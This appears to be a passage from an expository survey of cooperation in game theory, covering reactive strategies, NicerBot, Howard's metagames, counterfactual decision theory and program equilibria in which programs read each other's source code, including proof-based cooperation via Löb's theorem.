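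Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, find every equilibrium of this type in which both players use the same rule, for any finite number of actions. In additive games, each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the player's own action and one that depends on the other player's. With two actions, their conditions give exactly the three cases above: rules that always cooperate with each other, rules that always defect against each other, and rules that make the other player indifferent. They also show that a longer memory gives no advantage to a player who wants to deviate, because against someone who responds only to the last action, any strategy earns the same as one that ignores the past and plays each action with the same long-run frequency.

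Behaviour that nobody observes separates the good equilibria from the bad ones. Two players who always cooperate with each other never see a defection, so y never affects what they do. A player can raise his own y from 0.5 to 0.9 without changing his payoff, and his new rule is still a best response to the other's. But his responsiveness has fallen to 0.1, and the other player now does better by defecting. The reverse can happen between two players who always defect. Either can raise his x from 0 to 1 without changing his payoff, because the other never cooperates, and once x is above 1/3 the other does better by cooperating.

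Best-response reasoning thus does not determine a player's counterfactual strategy, the part of a rule that covers situations that do not arise. Yet the other player's best response depends on that part. Players may drift out of either equilibrium without ever making a choice that lowers their own payoff.

Whether a population learns to cooperate can depend on whether its members all learn at the same rate. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players with random initial values of x and y, in a game where the benefit of cooperating was twice the cost. At each step, every player adjusted his rule slightly in the direction that most increased his own average payoff against the whole population. When everyone adjusted at the same rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When the rates varied, it ended close to x = 1, with y just below the level at which forgiveness makes defection worthwhile.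 In both cases y first fell almost to zero throughout the population. Cooperation recovered only if enough players still had a high x at that point, and those players were the slow learners. Wolfe and Plotkin prove conditions on the spread of x under which the population converges to defection or to copying, but they show the effect of varied learning rates only in simulations.

Lesigang and colleagues tested how well different equilibria withstand new rules in a population whose members imitate successful players. Their game had a third, moderately cooperative action. Rules that made the other player indifferent were the most easily displaced, while equilibria in which everyone took the same action were the most robust. When full cooperation brought only a little more benefit than moderate cooperation, populations mostly settled on moderate cooperation.

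### Copiers and NicerBot

The formula for s₁ fails when both players copy exactly, because r₁r₂ is then 1 and the denominator is zero. Both equations reduce to s₁ = s₂, which holds for any shared cooperation rate from 0 to 1. Two copiers who start with the same action repeat it forever. If one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, they swap actions every round and each cooperates half the time. Their payoffs can be anything from 1 to 3, so whether copying is a best response to copying is undefined until something outside the rules picks a fixed point.

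An opening move can lead players who copy each other to cooperate. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a forum post on players who predict each other, describes a player who copies the predicted action but cooperates when the prediction is blank. Working out what two such players do starts with a blank prediction for one of them, chosen at random. That player cooperates, the other predicts this and cooperates too, and so on along the chain. Lesigang and colleagues need a similar condition for exact copiers, who count as a cooperative equilibrium only if their first action is cooperation.

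NicerBot is a program that removes the ambiguity without an opening move. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright, and otherwise it cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. In the notation above, x = 1 and y = ε. If two NicerBots both cooperate at a rate s, then

s = ε + (1 − ε)s,

which simplifies to εs = ε, so s must be 1. This holds however small ε is, as long as it isn't zero. Against an opponent who always defects, NicerBot cooperates only with probability ε, so it loses very little.

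The payoff that an almost exact copier earns against itself depends on the direction of its bias. Suppose a copier defects outright with probability ε and otherwise matches its opponent. Against itself, this gives s = (1 − ε)s, whose only solution is s = 0. If a copier instead does the opposite of the other's last action with probability ε, two of them cooperate half the time. When paired with themselves, NicerBot earns 3, the copier biased toward defection earns 1, and the copier that sometimes does the opposite earns 2. Only NicerBot is in equilibrium with itself. The other two respond so strongly to their opponent's behavior that a player facing either of them would gain by cooperating more.

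A small ε determines the cooperation rate the players end up at, but they get there slowly if they have to do it by responding to each other. If two NicerBots with an ε of 0.01 start from a cooperation rate of zero and repeatedly update to match each other, they need about 70 updates to reach a rate of one half and about 460 to reach 99 per cent.

*Pavlov Generalizes*, a forum post on strategies for repeated games, defines NicerBot differently, as a program that cooperates with a probability ε higher than its estimate of the other player's. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* uses the same definition and objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself. The objection is correct for this version, because a player who cooperates with probability 1 − ε already gets full cooperation in return and earns 3 + ε, compared with 3 for cooperating fully. The objection does not apply to the program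 described above, which matches its opponent with probability 1 − ε. If a player cooperates slightly less often, that program lowers its own cooperation rate by almost as much, and he loses nearly three times what he gains. That program is a best response to itself for any ε up to 2/3.

NicerBot's appeal depends on which other rules are in use. Suppose both players must choose between NicerBot with ε = 0.1 and permanent defection.

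| Player 1 / player 2 | NicerBot | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| NicerBot | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.3 |
| Always defect | 1.3, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

This is a Stag Hunt in which the good equilibrium is also the safer one. A player who abandons it alone loses 1.7, compared with only 0.1 for abandoning mutual defection alone. NicerBot is the better choice for a player who thinks the other will choose it with a probability above about 6 per cent.

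Defecting can be better than playing NicerBot if some players cooperate unconditionally. Against them, NicerBot gets 3 and a defector gets 4, so a player who expects unconditional cooperators to be more than 1.7 times as common as NicerBots should defect. *Pavlov Generalizes* gives the example of a rock engraved with "I cooperate". Cooperating with a rock is pointless, but NicerBot does so because it responds to how likely the other is to cooperate and not to the reason. No rule that responds only to actions can do better here, since a rock and a NicerBot behave identically towards a cooperator. To tell them apart, a player must know what the other would have done against a defector.

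### Howard's metagames

Nigel Howard's *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971) sets out a theory in which players respond to each other's rules. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport declared that the theory had resolved the paradox of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Taylor's *The Possibility of Cooperation* reconstructs the argument and rejects it.

Howard first lets player 2 choose a policy, which names an action for each action of player 1. There are four policies. C/C means always cooperate, D/D means always defect, C/D means copy player 1, and D/C means do the opposite. With the payoffs used here, the game becomes:

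| Player 1 / player 2 | C/C | D/D | C/D | D/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |

The only equilibrium is still mutual defection, with player 2 choosing D/D. Copying player 1's move would give player 1 a reason to cooperate, but when player 1 cooperates regardless, player 2 does better by switching to D/D and getting 4. One conditional player is not enough to sustain cooperation, because player 1's cooperation does not yet depend on player 2's policy.

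Howard therefore lets player 1 respond to player 2's policy. Player 1 now has sixteen policies, each assigning an action to each of player 2's four policies. The resulting game has three equilibria. Two lead to mutual cooperation, with player 2 copying player 1's action, and in the third both players defect whatever the other does. In Diffractor's hierarchy, player 2 is at level 1 and player 1 at level 2. Howard showed that once each player has had one turn at responding to the other, higher metagames add no new equilibrium outcomes.

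Howard expects cooperation because both players prefer either cooperative equilibrium to the defecting one. By itself, this is the same appeal to payoff dominance that leaves the hunters in doubt. A stronger argument uses one of player 1's sixteen policies, which is to cooperate if player 2 copies and defect otherwise. This policy is a best response to each of player 2's four policies. If player 2 expects player 1 to use it, copying gives player 2 a payoff of 3, always defecting gives 1, and the other two policies give 0, so player 2 copies and both cooperate.

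The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Peter Danielson favours the same policy, which he calls reciprocal cooperation. The policy succeeds where NicerBot fails because it cooperates with a copier and defects against a rock.

The argument works only if one player responds to the other's policy. If both respond only to actions, no similar argument works, because no response function is best against all the others. Permanent defection is a best response to an unconditional cooperator, while cooperation is a best response to a NicerBot. Howard's metagame gives a reason to choose the good equilibrium, which the symmetric response game does not, but it does so by ordering the players.

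Taylor objects to that order. In the original game the players choose simultaneously, without knowing each other's choices, and however much they reason about policies, each must finally choose to cooperate or defect. A referee could collect the policies and work out the actions, but then one player's action would in effect follow the other's. The referee would also need the two policies to be of different orders, because the two copiers, who each cooperate only if the other does, give him no definite answer. In Taylor's view, players whose choices depend on each other in this way are no longer playing the Prisoner's Dilemma.

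Howard might reply that the players are bargaining. Taylor notes that Howard often writes as if they were, though elsewhere Howard's players only predict each other correctly. Taylor answers that talking achieves nothing here unless agreements are binding, and that players who could make binding agreements would agree to cooperate. He adds that if the subject is bargaining, a one-shot game is the wrong model because it leaves out bluffs, threats, learning and the lower value of later payoffs.

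Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the last step. If metagame reasoning persuades one player to cooperate, the other can do better by defecting. Both players face this temptation, so there is a further game above Howard's with the same structure as the original, and mutual defection is again the equilibrium.

The apparent conflict with Howard's result that higher metagames add nothing new comes from different assumptions. In Howard's metagame, a player's policy determines his action, so he cannot keep the policy of copying and then defect against a cooperator. Robinson assumes that he can. If Robinson is right about the players' situation, the policies are only intentions, and a player's final action is as independent of the other's as in the original game. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) restates Howard's construction with probabilistic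 responses, but one player must still react to the other's whole policy.

In *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976), Howard called his solution descriptive, not normative. On that reading, it is a claim about how people who reason this way behave, not advice for a player in a sealed room whose choice has no connection with the other player's. Taylor's main objection still applies to that player, but it has much less force where players actually submit policies that determine their actions. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) analyses such a game, in which each player's policy can depend on how similar the two policies are. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of this game even though the underlying game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player has to move first.

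## The counterfactual evaluations the reasoning needs

Howard and Robinson disagree about whether a player who was going to copy the other's choice could defect instead while the other still cooperated. Every best response depends on an answer to a question like this, because a player has to compare his action with the alternatives he doesn't take. A counterfactual is a claim about what would happen in a situation that does not arise. Three kinds matter here, and they lead to different choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

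| Counterfactual | The player's question | Comparison in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | What if I acted otherwise and you stayed the same? | Defecting pays 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. | defect |
| Dependent | What if I acted otherwise and you had foreseen it? | If the other cooperates only when he foresees cooperation, cooperating pays 3 and defecting pays 1. | cooperate |
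| Observation | What would I do if I saw something that I never in fact see? | If the other reads my rule and picks his best action, copying him pays 3 and always cooperating pays 0. | copy |

The Nash equilibrium uses unilateral counterfactuals. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows how much can change if the counterfactual is dependent instead. A person sees $1,000 in a transparent box and can take either an opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who has been right about thousands of such choices has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that he would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that he would take both. Under the unilateral counterfactual, her prediction would have been the same whatever he chose, so taking both boxes brings him $1,000 more. Under the dependent one, her prediction would have been correct whatever he chose, so one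 box brings $1,000,000 and two bring $1,000. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, points out that the usual statement of the problem doesn't say which counterfactual holds. The predictor's perfect record doesn't settle this, because it covers only the choices that people made.

Observation counterfactuals concern a player's own behaviour. Abram Demski's forum post *The Happy Dance Problem* shows how easily a player can misjudge them. A man may receive $1,000, and if he does, he can do a happy dance. The embarrassment of dancing would be as bad for him as losing $100. He assigns probability 0.5 to getting no money, 0.4 to getting it and dancing, and 0.1 to getting it and not dancing. He must decide whether to adopt the rule of dancing if the money comes.

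If the dance has no effect on whether he gets the money, he shouldn't dance, because dancing is worth $450 on average and not dancing is worth $500. But suppose he evaluates the rule "if the money comes, I dance" by excluding only the case in which he gets the money and doesn't dance. His probability of getting the money is then 0.4/0.9, and the rule seems to be worth $400. The opposite rule excludes the case in which he gets the money and dances, so the probability is only 0.1/0.6 and the rule seems to be worth $167. Dancing looks better only because he already expected to dance, so refusing seems to make the money much less likely.

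The post's solution, which Demski credits mainly to a colleague, is to treat the rule as a fact about the man that holds whether or not the money comes. If four men in five are dancers and each man has an even chance of getting the money, learning that he isn't a dancer leaves his chance at one half. But the same three probabilities would also arise if half of all men were dancers and a fallible predictor gave the money to 80 per cent of the dancers and 20 per cent of the others. In that case dancing is worth $720 and not dancing $200. A man who knows only how often each outcome occurs therefore can't tell which rule is better. He must also know how his rule is connected with what he observes, and Demski concedes that it isn't clear how he would know this.

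### Perfect prediction

Fourny works out what happens when players use dependent counterfactuals throughout. His Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium applies to games played once, without mixed strategies, in which no player is indifferent between two outcomes. He assumes that the players know each other's strategies in every possible outcome, including those that don't occur (Necessary Knowledge of Strategies), and that they act rationally in all of them (Necessary Rationality). So if a player had acted otherwise, the other would have known it and would still have chosen rationally.

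A player's guaranteed minimum is the payoff he can be sure of by choosing the action with the best worst case. To find the equilibrium:

1. Remove every outcome that pays some player less than his guaranteed minimum.
2. Work out the guaranteed minimums again, ignoring the removed outcomes and any action that has no outcomes left.
3. Repeat until nothing more drops out.

| Game | First guaranteed minimum | Outcomes removed | Second guaranteed minimum | Outcomes removed | Equilibrium |
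|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | one cooperates, the other defects | 3 | both defect | both cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | one hunts stag, the other hare | 4 | both hunt hare | both hunt stag |
| Chicken | 1 | both go straight | 4 | all the rest | none |

Fourny gets the same results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken with slightly different payoffs. He does not work through the Stag Hunt, but his procedure applies to it directly.

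The first round needs little justification. A player who cooperates while knowing that the other will defect gets 0, and he would have got at least 1 by defecting, whatever the other player then did. The second round depends on the stronger assumptions. Suppose both players defect. If player 1 had cooperated instead, he would have known player 2's choice, and he would have been rational, because he is rational in every possible outcome. Cooperating with a player he knows is defecting is irrational, so player 2 must have been cooperating too. Player 1 would therefore have got 3 instead of 1, so defecting was irrational.

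Fourny gives a separate argument that cooperating is rational. Suppose both players cooperate, and player 1 asks what he would have got by defecting. Player 2 would have known this and defected too, rather than cooperate for a payoff of 0, so player 1 would have got 1 instead of 3.

This argument compares cooperation with mutual defection, which the players have just shown to be impossible for people like them. Fourny accepts this and models such cases with a logic in which impossible worlds need not obey the ordinary laws of logic. He also conjectures that players cannot simultaneously know all logical truths, be rational and know each other's strategies in every possible world. Anyone who thinks that counterfactuals about impossible situations have no definite truth value can reasonably reject the equilibrium.

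If an equilibrium exists, it is unique. Suppose two outcomes are left. At least one player acts differently in them, so he still has two actions, each with its own worst case. Because he is never indifferent, he prefers one worst case to the other, and the next round removes the outcome with the less preferred worst case. Elimination therefore continues until one outcome or none remains.

Uniqueness implies Pareto optimality. If another outcome were better for both players than the equilibrium, it would also meet every guaranteed minimum the equilibrium meets. So it would survive every round too, and the equilibrium would not be unique.

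Chicken has no equilibrium because each driver can make the same demand. Once the crash is ruled out, a driver who goes straight can count on the other to swerve, so he expects 4 and rejects anything less. No outcome gives both drivers 4. In Diffractor's hierarchy, two drivers who each assume the other will react have the same problem and crash. Fourny concludes only that the assumptions can't all hold in this game. In a computer search he describes, about 9 million of 12 million games with three actions per player had an equilibrium.

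The procedure can take many rounds. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's service game, two agents choose a quality from 0 to 7, and the only Nash equilibrium gives each 2. The game has ties, which Fourny excludes, but the procedure still works. The guaranteed minimum rises from 2 to 4, 6, 8 and then 9, which leaves only the outcome where both choose 7. Fourny reaches the same result in a smaller version of the Traveler's Dilemma.

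Nor does the procedure require the players to be in the same position. In one of Fourny's examples, player 1 chooses a row and player 2 a column:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Row F is player 1's best response to every column, so the only Nash equilibrium is F with C, with payoffs of 5 and 6. The guaranteed minimums are 5 and 3, and three outcomes meet them: D with A, F with B, and F with C. With the other outcomes ruled out, player 1 can be sure of 6 by choosing D, and player 2 can be sure of 8 by choosing A, so only D with A is left. Player 1 doesn't switch to F for a payoff of 7, because player 2 would have foreseen the switch and avoided A, which would have given player 2 a payoff of 0.

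Both players gain in this example, but Fourny notes that in some games one player gets less than at a Nash equilibrium. The selected outcome is also Pareto-optimal only among pure outcomes. If a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 10, the procedure selects mutual cooperation, where each player gets 3, although each would get about 3.67 on average if both cooperated with probability 2/3.

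Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy apply the same assumptions to games in which players take turns. Suppose player 1 can end the game, which gives each player 1, or hand control to player 2. Player 2 can then share, which gives each player 3, or take 4 and leave player 1 with 0. On the standard analysis, player 2 would take the 4, so player 1 ends the game. In the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, player 2 cannot take the 4, because player 1 would have foreseen it and never handed over control. Player 2 therefore shares, and both get 3. Dupuy derives from this the principle that people should never do something they could not have done if others had anticipated it.

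According to Fourny, this equilibrium always exists and is unique and Pareto-optimal. But nothing physically stops player 2 from taking the 4 once he has control. If he did, player 1's prediction would have been wrong, which the assumptions rule out.

### Other ways for choices to depend on each other

Douglas Hofstadter proposed a simpler form of dependence in *Scientific American* in 1983. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the right choice, all ideal reasoners facing the same problem will make the same choice. In a symmetric game, they therefore need to consider only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike, and they pick the best of these. He called this superrationality. It leads to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual stag hunting in the Stag Hunt and mutual swerving in Chicken.

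*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) proves that every symmetric game has a superrational outcome, with or without mixed strategies. That outcome can be worse for every player than a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players choose between two actions, and each gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The pure-strategy Nash equilibria give each player 1, while superrational players who can't randomise get 0. If they can randomise, each tosses a coin and gets 1/2 on average.

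Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma has the same problem on a larger scale. A prize of $1,000,000 goes to whoever sends in a letter, but only if exactly one person does. With n people, the superrational strategy is to send a letter with probability 1/n. With twenty people, each wins about $19,000 on average, and nobody wins 62 per cent of the time.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 10, randomising helps. Superrational players would cooperate with probability 2/3 and get an expected payoff of 3.67, which Fourny's procedure does not reach. But superrationality gives no answer for the two friends choosing between pubs, because the common choice that is best for one is not best for the other. Tohmé and Viglizzo show that mixed strategies don't help in a game of this kind.

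Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass make the weaker assumption that players are translucent, meaning that others may detect a change of plan. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma expects mutual cooperation but thinks that, if he switched to defection, the other player would notice with probability a and defect too. His expected payoff from switching would be 4 − 3a, so cooperating is better for him when a is above 1/3, the same threshold as for responsiveness.

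Halpern and Pass leave this probability open. They assume only that the players are rational, that each believes the others would still be rational if he acted otherwise, that each believes the others believe this, and so on. A player can then eliminate an action only if its best payoff is lower than the worst payoff of another action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can pay anything from 0 to 3 and defecting anything from 1 to 4, so both actions survive. Both also survive in the Stag Hunt and Chicken. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, proves that superrational outcomes always survive this elimination, but in these three games all other outcomes survive as well.

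Translucent players can't rule out mutual defection as Fourny's players do, because Fourny's argument needs player 1 himself to be rational in the situation where he cooperates. Halpern and Pass assume only that the other player would be rational there.

Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibria use conditional probabilities instead of claims about what the other player would do. The players share a joint probability distribution over their actions, and any action a player might take must have the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma assign probability 0.99 to mutual cooperation and 0.01 to mutual defection. Each then expects 3 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects. As the probability of mutual defection shrinks to zero, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches one, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn's definition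 uses limits like this one because probabilities conditional on an action with probability zero are undefined.

Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. Spohn proved that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium, and that every pure outcome at least as good for every player as some Nash equilibrium is one too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) extends these proofs. In Chicken, mutual swerving gives each driver more than the mixed equilibrium's expected payoff of 2. Mutual swerving is a dependency equilibrium when each driver believes that the other will swerve only half the time if he himself goes straight.

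| Concept | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium | both cooperate | both hunt stag | none |
| Superrationality | both cooperate | both hunt stag | both swerve |
| Halpern and Pass's test | all four outcomes | all four outcomes | all four outcomes |
| Dependency equilibria in pure actions | both cooperate, or both defect | both hunt stag, or both hunt hare | every outcome except the crash |

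Dependency equilibria thus allow good outcomes as well as bad ones, much as response functions do. They also require the players to share the same conditional beliefs. Treutlein considers this requirement too restrictive unless something makes the beliefs match, such as repeated interaction or players simulating each other.

### Correlation and influence

Critics object that this reasoning confuses correlation with influence. Two players who think alike may tend to choose alike, but neither can change what the other does. Whatever player 2 chooses, player 1 gets one unit more by defecting. If he cooperates because cooperation would be good news about player 2, he is following what David Lewis called "an irrational policy of managing the news".

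*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example where managing the news is clearly a mistake. An artificial agent that trades shares faces a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends it a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. If the agent receives the message and pays, it can infer that there is no scandal, so it loses $100 million. If it refuses, it can infer that there is one, so it loses $150 million. Paying therefore looks better to an agent that goes by conditional probabilities, but it does nothing to prevent a scandal. On average, an agent that would pay loses $100.2 million and one that would refuse loses $0.6 million.

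Yet Soares and Fallenstein defend cooperation between two identical deterministic programs. Many decision theorists hold that even these programs should defect, because neither affects the other. Soares and Fallenstein answer that the two choices are logically connected. One program can't cooperate while the other defects, so neither can get the payoff of 4 that makes defection attractive. They add that the match need not be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice 90 per cent of the time, then with the payoffs used here cooperating brings 2.7 on average and defecting brings 1.3.

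They also accept that if someone could alter one of the programs after the copying but before it acts, that program should defect. The alteration would break the connection between the programs, and the other would still cooperate.

Fourny, following Dupuy, replies more generally that causal independence does not imply counterfactual independence. He cites entangled particles, where one can say that a different measurement result on one side would have meant a different result on the other, although neither causes the other. He also distinguishes his counterfactuals from conditional probabilities. That distinction matters in the blackmail case. If the agent had refused, the researcher would have predicted it, but whether there was a scandal would not have changed. With no scandal, she would have sent no message and the agent would have lost nothing. An agent that treats the prediction, but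 not the scandal, as depending on its choice therefore refuses to pay.

These replies show that dependence makes sense, but not that it exists between any particular pair of players. Two copies of a program have it, as does someone facing a predictor who would have been right either way, but two strangers who both reason well may not. Hofstadter's argument that they will reach the same answer doesn't establish that they do, because two players who are both convinced that defection dominates also reach the same answer. According to Fourny, when Hofstadter put a twenty-person Prisoner's Dilemma to his colleagues, Martin Gardner saw the connection with Newcomb's problem but still defected.

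Fourny argues that the players' reasoning leads to his equilibrium as long as they believe in perfect prediction, even if the belief is false. That is correct if both believe it. If only one does, that player cooperates while the other defects, and gets 0. Fourny also suggests that players could sign a contract to act as if they believed it, but players who can make binding agreements no longer face a dilemma, as Taylor pointed out in criticizing Howard.

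### Evaluations that experience never tests

A player can be wrong about a situation that never arises and get no evidence of the mistake. In the five-and-ten problem, a puzzle about programs that reason about themselves, the mistake itself can prevent the situation from arising.

Suppose a program must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. It searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice, and acts on the first proof that ranks the two. If it finds a proof of "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it takes the five. The quoted sentence is then true, because the program does not take the ten, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false.

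The program can work this out from its own code, so it can prove that if the sentence has a proof, the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the sentence itself. A program that finds this proof first will take the five. Its logic is sound, and it will never get a result that contradicts its low estimate of the ten.

Using probabilities instead of proofs does not remove the problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a worse action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. When it evaluates the best action, it therefore assumes that it is damaged and needs an expensive reset, so the action looks bad. That assumption is correct in the rare cases where the agent would take the action, but wrong about what would happen if the agent chose it while undamaged.

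The happy dancer can trap himself in the same way. In a reply to comments on his post, Demski considers a man who is certain he will dance if he gets the money. If the man evaluates rules by excluding cases, refusing to dance excludes every case with money in it, so he goes on dancing. Conversely, if he is certain he won't dance, dancing seems to lose him the money. Both expectations are fixed points, because each leads to the behaviour he expects. Demski considers having the man pick the better expectation, but notes that the man would then need a further counterfactual about which expectation he would end up with.

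In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such errors can preserve both bad and good outcomes. Suppose two players each copy the other's last action, and both start by defecting. Each wrongly believes the other would reciprocate cooperation only 20 per cent of the time, so he expects 0.6 from permanent cooperation and 1 from defection. Permanent cooperation would actually bring him 3, but neither player finds this out unless one of them accepts a short-term loss to try it.

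Suppose two players always cooperate, and each believes that the other would answer every defection with defection. In fact each would forgive 90 per cent of the time. A player who knew this would switch to permanent defection and get 3.7 instead of 3. As long as both stay mistaken, neither defects, and they remain at the Pareto-optimal outcome.

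## Programs that can read each other

Making counterfactual strategies visible is one way to correct mistaken beliefs about them. Each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code before choosing an action.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one per player, where no player can raise their expected payoff by submitting a different program. It is a Nash equilibrium of a response game whose response functions are programs.

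### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which later writers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the idea back to work by McAfee in 1984.

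CliqueBot avoids one of Taylor's objections to Howard's metagames, because comparing two texts always gives a definite answer and neither program has to be of a higher order than the other. Tennenholtz presents program equilibrium as a rigorous way to carry out the conditional moves that Howard and Danielson had discussed.

The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if two communities write slightly different versions of CliqueBot, the versions defect against each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that some programs can't be identical. For example, two charitable funds run by AI systems may each need code for their own causes.

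### The folk theorem for programs

The same construction works in any game. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to when he responds as well as he can. It is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 in the Stag Hunt and 1 in Chicken. Suppose a profile of mixed strategies gives each player at least his threat point. Both players submit a program that plays its player's part of the profile if the other program is identical, and otherwise plays the strategy that holds the other player to his threat point. A player who deviates gets no more than his threat point, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium.

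In a two-player program equilibrium, each player gets at least his threat point, which he can guarantee by submitting a program that ignores the other's code and plays the mixed strategy with the best worst case. Tennenholtz concludes that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible payoffs that give each player at least his threat point. This is a folk theorem, like the ones for repeated games, but it applies to a game played once. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) prove a similar result in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* for two-player games in which players make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. In their model, each player can also choose not to commit and play the original game as it stands.

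These theorems allow both good and bad outcomes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Another equilibrium is a pair of programs that has player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate a third of the time. Player 1 then gets 1 and player 2 gets 3.67, which is Pareto-optimal but leaves player 1 no better off than if both had defected.

In Chicken, mutual swerving is an equilibrium when players submit programs, though not when they choose actions directly. But in another equilibrium, each program swerves only 22 per cent of the time. The drivers then crash 61 per cent of the time, and each expects a payoff of about 1, half of what the ordinary mixed equilibrium gives them. Neither can do better by submitting a more cautious program, because the other program would respond by always going straight.

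Mutual best response among programs therefore allows a Pareto-optimal outcome in every game but does not select it over other outcomes. Players may also aim for different equilibria. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. This is an example of the commitment races problem.

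The choice of commitment device may partly determine which equilibrium the players reach. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a working-paper version of the study by Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of sellers who promise to match their competitors' prices. Such promises can make the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller, which benefits the sellers but harms their customers, who are not players in the game. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, claims that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve Pareto efficiency, though the paper is marked as preliminary and incomplete.

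### An inefficient equilibrium that looks stable

*Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) gives an example of a bad equilibrium that small mistakes would not dislodge. A p-cliquebot cooperates with probability p if the other program is of its own kind, and otherwise defects. When two of them play each other, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 2p. If p is 0.1, that is 1.2, far below the 3 each would get from full cooperation. But a player who submits any other kind of program, even the original CliqueBot in the hope of full cooperation, faces certain defection and gets at most 1.

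Kosoy tests stability with thermodynamic equilibria, in which players choose programs by the log-linear rule, so worse programs are exponentially rarer. The temperature, which sets the amount of error, then shrinks to zero. Kosoy believes unconditional defection fails this test. Many programs do equally well against a defector, and some of them do better against the other programs that players occasionally submit by mistake. A pair of p-cliquebots passes whenever p is above zero. Kosoy gives no proof of this, but against a p-cliquebot, any other kind of program lowers its player's payoff by at least 2p, so players choose it less and less often as the temperature falls.

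The test therefore removes mutual defection, where each player gets 1, but keeps an equilibrium where each gets 1.02. The same problem arises in the Stag Hunt. Suppose two programs each hunt stag half the time with their own kind and always hunt hare with any other program. Each player expects 2.25, and one who deviates gets at most 2.

Kosoy describes a p-cliquebot as an infinite tower of threats. The first threat is to defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate with probability p, the second is to defect against anyone who doesn't make the first threat, and so on. If the tower were finite, nobody would have a reason to make the highest threat, so nobody would have a reason to make the one below it, and so on down to the first. As a remedy, Kosoy restricts players to response functions with small built-in errors, which cut the tower off.

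### Cooperating because of a proof

A program can avoid CliqueBot's dependence on exact wording by examining what the other program does instead of how it is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses such programs, building on work by Bárász and colleagues (2014) and by Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022). Its main example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches all proofs up to a set length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

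DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself, even though the proof searches look circular. Each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about it. Both searches succeed because of Löb's theorem, the result that led a program to take the five-dollar note in the five-and-ten problem. Let s be the sentence "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot".

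1. If s has a short enough proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, so s is true. The proof system can establish this from the code, so it proves "if s has a proof, then s".
2. Arithmetic allows sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a proof, then s".
3. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof of s. So if L has a proof, s has one too.
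4. Combining this with step 1 gives "if L has a proof, then s". But that is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, step 3 gives a proof of s. Both copies find it and cooperate.

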